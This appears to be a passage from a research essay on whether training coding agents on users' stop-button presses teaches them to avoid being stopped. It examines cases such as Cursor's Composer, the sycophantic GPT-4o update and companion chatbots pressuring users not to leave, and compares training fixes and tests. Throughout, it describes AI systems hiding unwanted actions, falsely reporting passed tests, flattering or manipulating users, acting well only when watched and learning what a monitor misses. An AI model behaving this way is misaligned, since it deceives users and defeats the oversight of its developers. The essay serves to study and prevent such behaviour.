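Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model learns from live use, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and won't put up with cheating for long. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each hack shows the developer a flaw in the training to fix.

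The argument depends on that condition. Users can report only what they notice, and a training signal can include only what their reactions reveal. The table shows how these limits apply to four behaviours. Cursor reports only the first behaviour, so the two right-hand columns are inferences.

| Behaviour | What the user sees | Likely effect on complaints | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
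| Asking instead of editing | Every question | More, once the questions become tiresome | The share of responses with edits |
| Installing unwanted software in the background | Usually nothing | Fewer than for a visible installation | A comparison of the machine before and after |
| Claiming that failed tests passed | The claim | Fewer, until someone runs the tests | Running the tests again |
| Writing insecure code | The code, but seldom the flaw | Little or none | A security scanner |

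Cursor's own example doesn't quite fit the argument either. Users could see that Composer was asking more questions, but Cursor says it discovered this through monitoring. Cursor doesn't explain in its post how it found the broken tool calls. Both behaviours are easy to count once a developer knows what to look for, but hidden steps are hard to count because they look much like ordinary background processes.

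Cursor also reports that it found unwanted behaviour while monitoring Composer 2's simulated training. The model started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and none of its other tools, so the developers added rewards to discourage these habits. An agent that changed files through terminal commands would also be harder to score if a developer computed rewards from a record of calls to the editing tool, even if the agent had no tendency to hide anything.

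The same report mentions a test of how well the model handles interruptions mid-run. Cursor's staff selected the cases and wrote scoring guides for them, but they don't publish the results. Such a test can show whether the agent resumes unwanted work after an interruption, but it would miss an agent that hid the work so well that nobody interrupted it.

Cursor expects agents to spend more time in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This could help by making the signal less dependent on stops. But users would also see fewer of the steps, and a finished result doesn't show everything the agent did to the machine.

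### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT is harder to reconcile with the idea that users expose reward hacking, because the users who tried the flawed model liked it. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a chat model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how memory was used and how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy,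 and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the ratings. The case therefore doesn't isolate the ratings' effect the way Han and colleagues' experiment isolated the effect of rewarding hearts.

Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and so did the trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable test and trial results and released the update.

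The user trial could hardly have settled the matter, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on ratings makes a model more agreeable, and users rate agreeable answers higher, then further ratings will make the training look successful. A developer who trained on stops and then chose between versions by their stop rates would make the same mistake.

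Wider use quickly exposed the problem. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The quick discovery partly supports Jackson and colleagues' argument. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, and the behaviour was visible in its answers. A coding agent's hidden installation could easily have gone unnoticed for longer.

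OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some users an early trial version. It didn't say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful.

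In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with answers that please at first and disappoint later. It would help less when users never learn that an answer was bad, or when they keep coming back for reasons other than satisfaction.

### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

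Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. A user who says goodbye to one is about to end the session, much as stopping an agent ends a run. So an app that discourages users from leaving shows what stop avoidance might look like in conversation.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises studies of how companion chatbots respond when users say goodbye. In an audit of six popular apps, researchers held short conversations with each chatbot, said goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. Of the 1,000 replies from the five commercial apps, 374 put emotional pressure on the user to stay. These included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, suggestions that the chatbot would suffer, and hints about something the user would miss. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish,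 which aims to support mental health, produced none.

Pressure to stay prolonged conversations in an experiment with 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell, and 3.6 when the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing first. Curiosity accounted for part of the difference, but the researchers found no sign that enjoyment did. Participants who received more forceful replies sometimes stayed to protest, so a developer who measured engagement by message count would mistake their annoyance for engagement.

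A developer who rewarded every reply that got an answer would favour these farewells. A longer-term measure might not correct the error. In another experiment, people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. The "one more thing" reply got about the same ratings as a neutral one. Only the more forceful tactics, such as a chatbot that pretended to grab the user's arm, clearly made people want to leave. Participants were reacting to an imagined app, but their ratings suggest that the most effective tactic may also be the one least likely to make users give up the app.

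None of this shows that training on engagement caused the farewells. The researchers leave open whether the farewells come from such training, from developers' instructions to the chatbot, or as a side effect of other training. A model could also have learned them from ordinary text, since people often ask a departing friend to stay longer.

Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps, even though the company says it trains on its users' reactions. Chai reports that it deployed a reward model trained on them in March 2023, and Irvine and colleagues ran their experiments on its app. Its low rate makes it less likely that training on user reactions alone explains manipulative farewells. But this doesn't prove that Chai's training was harmless, because nobody audited the same app before and after that training, and the other companies may also train on engagement.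 To find the cause, a developer would have to train otherwise identical chatbots with and without the engagement reward and compare how they respond when users say goodbye.

### Which user actions the data policies cover

Developers' data policies set limits on which user actions can enter training, though they don't show which ones do. GitHub changed its policy for Copilot, its coding assistant, on April 24, 2026. Since then, GitHub has used data from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train its models unless they opt out. Its list includes:

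- what users type and the code that Copilot sees
- suggestions that users accept or modify
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings
- file names and the way users move around a project
- interactions with features such as chat and inline suggestions

The list doesn't mention stops or regenerations. Its last item could include both, but GitHub doesn't say whether it does. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. It gives no figures, and as with Tab, acceptance alone doesn't show that the code was better.

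Cursor's policy is similarly broad. If users turn off Privacy Mode, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on prompts, code, "editor actions" and other actions. Clicking a stop button could well count as an action, but the policy doesn't mention it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, found the same wording still in force on September 9, 2026. With Privacy Mode on, Cursor promises not to train on customer data.

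These choices also affect whose reactions a model learns from. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes accounts provided by companies and other organisations from training, and Cursor's training data leaves out everyone who uses Privacy Mode. If programmers in large companies review an agent's work more strictly than people working alone, the training data will underrepresent their objections, even though they will also be given the trained model.

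## Ways to learn from stops without penalising them

A developer who is free to train on stops doesn't have to score them as failures. The developer could estimate the reward the run would have received if it had finished, have a copy of the model finish it, or work out which step the user objected to. Researchers have tested parts of these methods on language models, but mostly on answers cut off by a length limit rather than by a user.

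### Estimating the rest of the run

Take the agent that earns one point for each of five subtasks and gets stopped after the second. It scores 2 against an average of 4, so training makes the run less likely, although it might have gone on to earn the other three points. *Bootstrapping* fills in the missing reward with an estimate from a critic. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training should do this whenever something other than the task itself ends a run. The target for the last step is then

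y = r, if the task really ended

y = r + γ · v(s′), if something else cut the run off

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation at the cut-off, v is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come and γ is the discount factor. If the agent usually completes two more subtasks from that point, v(s′) is 2. Without discounting, the stopped run counts as 2 + 2 = 4, which is the average, so the stop has no effect on training.

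Pardo and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. A one-legged robot trained in runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. They say the method suits any cause of early termination, as long as the critic's estimates are reliable.

A critic can also score steps separately. Suppose it estimates the README agent's chance of success at 0.6 at the start, 0.7 after the agent reads the right file and 0.3 after the agent starts the installation. Reading the file then scores +0.1, starting the installation scores −0.4, and the stop adds nothing.

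Some developers already bootstrap when they train language models. *T2SPO* (2026), a method for training agents, uses a value of zero when a task ends and the critic's estimate when a run is cut short. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, updates a model on unfinished answers. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62% on a maths competition, and training took 60% less time than the ordinary method. The method assumes that the last token written leaves the critic's estimate unchanged. This is reasonable for one token, but an agent's last action may be a whole installation command. Making the same assumption there would leave the step that provoked the stop unscored.

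Training the critic to estimate the value of stopped runs is harder. ByteDance's critic learns only from finished answers, which works because the training software resumes each unfinished answer in the next round. Nobody resumes a run that a user stopped. If users stop every installation they see, the critic learns about installations only from the ones they missed. If the developer scored those runs as successes, the critic would give the stopped README run a high value too. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding the installation, but it wouldn't learn to avoid installing the software either.

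Bootstrapping also gives the wrong result when a user stops because they have had enough help. The task is over, but the formula would still credit the agent for text the user didn't need.

Many developers can't use the formula directly because they train without a critic. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares the final score of each run with those of other runs on the same task. *PS-PPO* (2026) explains that developers commonly give every token in an answer the same weight instead of estimating values token by token. A half-finished run then has no v(s′). The developer could fill in the average score of the finished runs in the group, but the model would then learn nothing from the stopped run, just as if the developer had deleted it. Adding a critic could make training less stable, since *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the critic as a major source of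 instability when training language models.

### Weighting the runs that finish

A developer can also discard stopped runs and give more weight to similar runs that finished. A finished run that had probability p of being stopped counts as 1/(1 − p) runs.

Suppose an agent does 100 short tasks and 100 long ones. If every run finished, it would succeed on 90% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones, or 70% overall. Users stop 10% of the short runs and 50% of the long ones, regardless of how well the runs are going. Of the 140 runs that finish, 106 succeed, or 76%. If each finished short run counts as 1/0.9 runs and each finished long run counts as 2, the estimate returns to 70%.

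Now suppose users stop 80% of the long runs that would fail and 20% of those that would succeed. They still stop half the long runs, so the weights stay the same. But 40 of the 50 finished long runs now succeed, and the weighted estimate rises to 85%.

The weights can correct only for things the developer has measured, such as the length of the task. Users often stop because the work is bad, and the log doesn't record that. A developer who could measure the quality of every run could use that measurement as the reward and wouldn't need the weights. Weighting also fails when users stop almost every run of some kind. If they stop 99%, each run that finishes counts as 100, and a single lucky success can dominate the update. In the invented example of the agent that shows its plan, users stop every unwanted run, so no finished runs of that kind are left to weight. No one seems to have published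 a test of this weighting on language models trained on users' stops.

### Finishing the run in a sandbox

The developer could finish a copy of the stopped run to see how it would have ended, rather than estimate it. When the user clicks stop, the agent halts immediately. Software copies the conversation and project files into a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where programs can't affect anything outside. A copy of the model continues the work there, and a grader scores the result. This adapts the method in *Enter the Matrix*, in which an interrupted grid-world agent kept earning reward in a simulation and did not interfere with the stop button.

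The paper also considers replacing the reward the agent lost, but points out that the right amount is hard to calculate. A simulation can have a similar problem. If the task is harder there, the agent may learn to avoid interruptions, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to get itself interrupted. For example, a sandbox without internet access would make many coding tasks harder, while a lenient grader would let the agent gain reward from being stopped.

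The developer also has to decide which runs to grade. In the invented example, suppose wanted work scores +1 and unwanted work scores −3, whether it finishes on the user's machine or in the sandbox.

| How the developer scores the runs | Shows its plan | Hides its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Grades stopped runs in the sandbox, gives all others +1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Grades every run by whether the user wanted the work | 0.20 | 0.20 |
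| Grades every run by whether the code passes its tests, and it always does | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, hiding the plan benefits the agent more than it did under the original penalty, because every stop on unwanted work now exposes the agent to a score of −3. Grading every run removes this advantage. The second row also gives the agent a reason to plan less unwanted work, whereas the third does not account for the user's objection.

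Even in the second row, the agent gains nothing by showing its plan, although a visible plan saves the user from undoing unwanted work. This indifference satisfies the idea of safe interruptibility, but a developer who wants agents to make stopping easy would have to reward them for it separately.

Sandbox completion takes a lot of compute, since the copy may have hours of work left and may need a simulated user to answer its questions. It also requires a usable copy of the user's computer. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions with new agents, but had to leave out sessions that depended on outside resources such as GitHub pages. When they invited people to replay their own sessions, they rebuilt each project from the files that the original agent had read or written. The rebuilt projects had no installed dependencies, network access or running services.

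Some actions can't be repeated or undone. If the agent emailed a customer before the stop, the sandbox can't recall the message, and if the agent was about to send one, the sandbox has to invent the reply. A grader who looks only at the finished code would also miss damage the agent had done to the user's data. The developer would need to score irreversible actions when they happen, separately from the final result. Otherwise an agent could make a risky change in the first few seconds and still earn full marks for the work its copy completed afterwards.

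Nobody appears to have tried this with users' stops and a language model. The closest tested practice is ByteDance's, in which a model resumes its own unfinished maths answers, though that doesn't require copying a machine or undoing any actions.

### Scoring the step the user objected to

A developer who knows why the user stopped can score the faulty step and leave the stop itself unscored. The user's next message often contains the reason, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' method already uses that message to score individual tokens. But in the earlier experiments on chat logs, training on the content of complaints didn't always improve the model.

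If the user sends no message, a classifier could try to separate errors from changes of mind. It would also have to find the error, which may have happened well before the stop. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of them, the decisive mistake came by step 7. The runs became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible failure appeared around step 16. A user who stopped the agent at step 16 would be reacting to a mistake made about nine steps earlier.

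Zhao and colleagues built a dataset, SWE-INTERVENE, that labels individual actions. It contains 6,923 decision points from coding sessions, about a third of them from SWE-chat. Each point comes just before the agent carries out an action, and has one of three labels:

- *Allow*: the agent should go ahead.
- *Redirect*: the agent should get corrective feedback and propose something else.
- *Hard pause*: the agent needs information, permission or a preference that only a human can supply.

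GPT-5.5 assigned the labels after reading what happened next, based on whether the problem really threatened the task, whether the agent had already noticed it and begun to recover, and what loss an intervention would prevent. These criteria also suit user stops. If a user lost patience and stopped an agent that had found its own mistake and was fixing it, the label would be "allow", so a developer who used the labels wouldn't penalise the repair.

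A developer training on stops could give a lower score to steps labelled "redirect" and treat those labelled "hard pause" as points where the agent should have asked. If every step before a stop were labelled "allow", the developer would leave the whole run unscored. This adapts the work of Zhao and colleagues, who didn't try to explain users' stops or train the coding agent on the labels.

GPT-5.5's labels aren't accurate enough to use without checking. Human reviewers examined 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570 (25.3%). They kept GPT-5.5's label unless the record clearly contradicted it, so the real error rate may be higher. Because they concentrated on proposed interventions, the audit doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 allowed an action it should have flagged.

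The labels also record whether an intervention would help the agent complete its task, which may not be what the user wants. The README agent could have installed the software and then edited the file correctly, so its installation might well get "allow" even though the user objected. Zhao and colleagues describe each label as a judgement made in hindsight. The log shows only one continuation, so nobody measured what would have happened otherwise.

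Zhao and colleagues used the labels to train a small separate model, a "sentinel", to check each action before the agent carries it out. With the larger sentinel, Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 software tasks instead of 15. The researchers judged 109 of the sentinel's 242 interventions beneficial and 27 harmful. On held-out data, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 93 out of 100 for hard pauses but 66 for redirects. The lower score is a drawback for scoring faulty steps, which depends mainly on redirects.

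A sentinel can use the information in users' objections without changing the agent's weights, so the agent gets no training pressure to avoid stops. But if the developer later trained the agent with the sentinel running, the agent could learn which actions the sentinel fails to catch.

Reason labels don't remove the advantage of hiding faulty steps if the developer looks for those steps only in stopped runs. An unwanted installation that nobody notices gets neither a label nor a lower score. As with the sandbox, the developer has to apply the same judgement to runs that users let finish. Q-OIL's separate critics don't solve this either, since they need a task reward that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault.

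### Checking for stop avoidance

Whichever method developers use, they should report the stop rate alongside measures that don't depend on users' reactions. The table shows what would probably happen to each measure as stops became rarer.

| Measure | If the work improves | If the model avoids stops |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings or test results for a random sample of runs, including unstopped ones | Rise | Stay flat or fall |
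| Share of changes to the machine that appear in what the user sees | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Time between showing an irreversible action and carrying it out | Stays about the same or grows | Shrinks |
| Share of questions whose answers change what the agent does | Stays about the same or rises | Falls, if the agent asks in order to end its turn |

The second measure requires comparing the machine's state before and after the run, because the agent's own report may leave out some changes. The effect of the agent's questions is a more useful measure than their number, since an agent can avoid stops by asking more questions or fewer.

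Each measure can also change for harmless reasons. For example, agents run more background processes when their tasks get longer, so the developer should compare versions on a fixed set of tasks. The developer also needs to keep the measures out of the reward, because a model rewarded for visible steps might fill the screen with trivial ones and hide the important change among them.

### An experiment with matched runs

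To find out which lesson a model has learned, researchers could vary what users can see and whether they can stop the agent, while keeping everything else the same:

1. Take one coding agent and make two copies. Train both on the same tasks with the same simulated users, who object to the same unwanted steps. Subtract a point for each stop from one copy and leave stops unscored for the other.
2. Give both copies new tasks. Run each task several times from the same starting files. In some runs the user sees every command, and in others only the agent's messages. In some the stop button works, and in others it doesn't.
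3. Tell the agent which conditions apply, since it can't respond to a difference it doesn't know about.
4. Compare the machine before and after each run, and count the unwanted changes.

Suppose the copy trained without the penalty makes unwanted changes in 20% of runs under all conditions. If the penalised copy's rate is 10% under all conditions, it has learned to do better work. If its rate is 10% when the user can see the commands but 25% when they can't, it has learned to behave better only when watched. An agent that rushes its irreversible steps only when the stop button works is probably trying to finish before the user can react.

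An agent might also hide its steps whether or not anyone is watching. Its results would be similar under all conditions, so the researchers would have to compare its messages and its use of background processes with those of the unpenalised copy. The agent might also recognise that the test is artificial, as Cursor says Composer sometimes does.

The experiment needs simulated users who object to roughly the same things as real ones. Kim and colleagues' simulator is a promising start. It reads a recorded coding session and lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy each request and what led the user to make it. After each turn by a new agent, a language model checks the agent's work against this list and writes the simulated user's next message. If the new agent never makes the mistake that annoyed the original user, the simulated user shouldn't complain about it.

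Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 sessions. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them, then scored each replay by how much of the work the agent completed and how few messages the user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23, a win rate of 66% with ties counted as half. With three other simulators, its win rate was 51–56%. The simulated user therefore responds to whether the agent avoids those actions, but not very reliably. In 52% of the replays, it also asked for work that the real user had never requested.

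Sixteen participants replayed their own sessions and said that 49% of the simulated user's messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% didn't. These ratings cover what the simulated user wrote, but an experiment on stop avoidance depends on when users stop an agent and what they fail to notice.

The simulator isn't realistic enough in those respects. It replies only after the agent has finished a turn, so it never stops a run midway. It also reads every command and its result, so an agent can hardly hide anything from it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may only skim the commands and results. The simulator also ignores anything for which the recording contains no evidence. If training produced a new way of hiding installations, the simulator might see it and still not object.

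Researchers could adapt the simulator by calling it after every command and hiding some of the commands from it. That might be enough to find out whether a stop penalty can teach a model to avoid stops. To estimate how often this would happen with real users, they would also need data on which steps people read and how quickly they react.

Kim and colleagues' scoring formula would be a poor training reward for a related reason. It multiplies the share of goals that the agent met by

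(messages the real user sent + 1) / (messages the simulated user sent + 1)

not counting the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 60% of the goals and the real user sent five messages. If the simulated user also sends five, the score is 60. If the agent gives the simulated user less to react to, and it sends only two, the score doubles to 120. This makes sense for ranking finished agents, where needing less supervision is a benefit. In training, it would reward an agent for keeping the user quiet. For the experiment, researchers should report the share of goals met separately. Kim and colleagues' judge already assesses that share without reading the user's messages.

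### Leaving stops out of training

The most cautious option is to keep stops out of the training signal. The developer could train on tasks with independent graders and use stops only to find faults. Staff could read the README session, see that the agent installs software unasked, and write new training tasks in which that counts as an error. Because stops never affect the training score, the agent has no direct reason to avoid or provoke them. The stop rate also remains more useful for monitoring.

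The argument for not penalising stops is fairly strong while so little is known about why people stop. Users also push back in messages far more often than they interrupt, so those messages contain much of the same information. But training on them could teach an agent to avoid complaints by hiding its mistakes.

Training can leave out the stop signal without deleting the stopped runs. The closest evidence on deletion comes from answers that exceed the length limit. *DAPO* (2025) reports that excluding these answers made training more stable and improved results, because a length penalty can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. But in *VL Norm* (2025), excluding them produced the longest answers of all the methods compared, probably because answers over the limit were no longer penalised.

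Deletion can also remove too much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers were too long. Excluding them discarded most of the batch, and the reward stopped improving. Part of the reason is that GRPO gets no training signal, beyond minor auxiliary terms, from a group whose answers all earn the same reward (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025). If users stop most attempts at a difficult task, deleting those attempts may leave only successes, and the model would learn almost nothing from them.

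Zhou and colleagues show what deletion trains a model to do. If both the model and the critic learn only from finished runs, and the critic is accurate, training maximises

E[R | finished] instead of E[R]

which is the average reward of the runs that finish, however few they are. They tested this on coding problems with a 9-billion-parameter model. The reward for finished answers rose while the share of answers cut off approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low.

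This objective has one advantage for stops. In the invented example, the agent that shows its plan finishes only wanted work, so its finished runs average 1.00 when graded by their real value to the user. The agent that hides its plan finishes 76 wanted runs and 10 unwanted ones, which average (76 − 30) / 86 = 0.53. Deletion would therefore favour showing the plan, but agents would still have an incentive to get stopped before failing.

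Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic on the cut-off answers while still excluding them from the model's training. The low rewards of these answers reduce the critic's estimate, so finished answers tend to score above it and training encourages the model to finish. This worked better than either alternative for answers that were too long. If it were applied to stops that score zero, it would again reward the agent for whatever prevents a stop, including hiding its plan.

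A developer who excludes stops from training needs another source of rewards that covers every run, and loses some information that automatic graders are unlikely to supply. For example, an agent's code may pass its tests whether or not the agent installed unwanted software, and the user's stop may be the only sign that they objected. Staff can read some of those sessions, but not millions of them. A company that uses stop rates to choose which version to release also still penalises stops, even if it excludes them from training.
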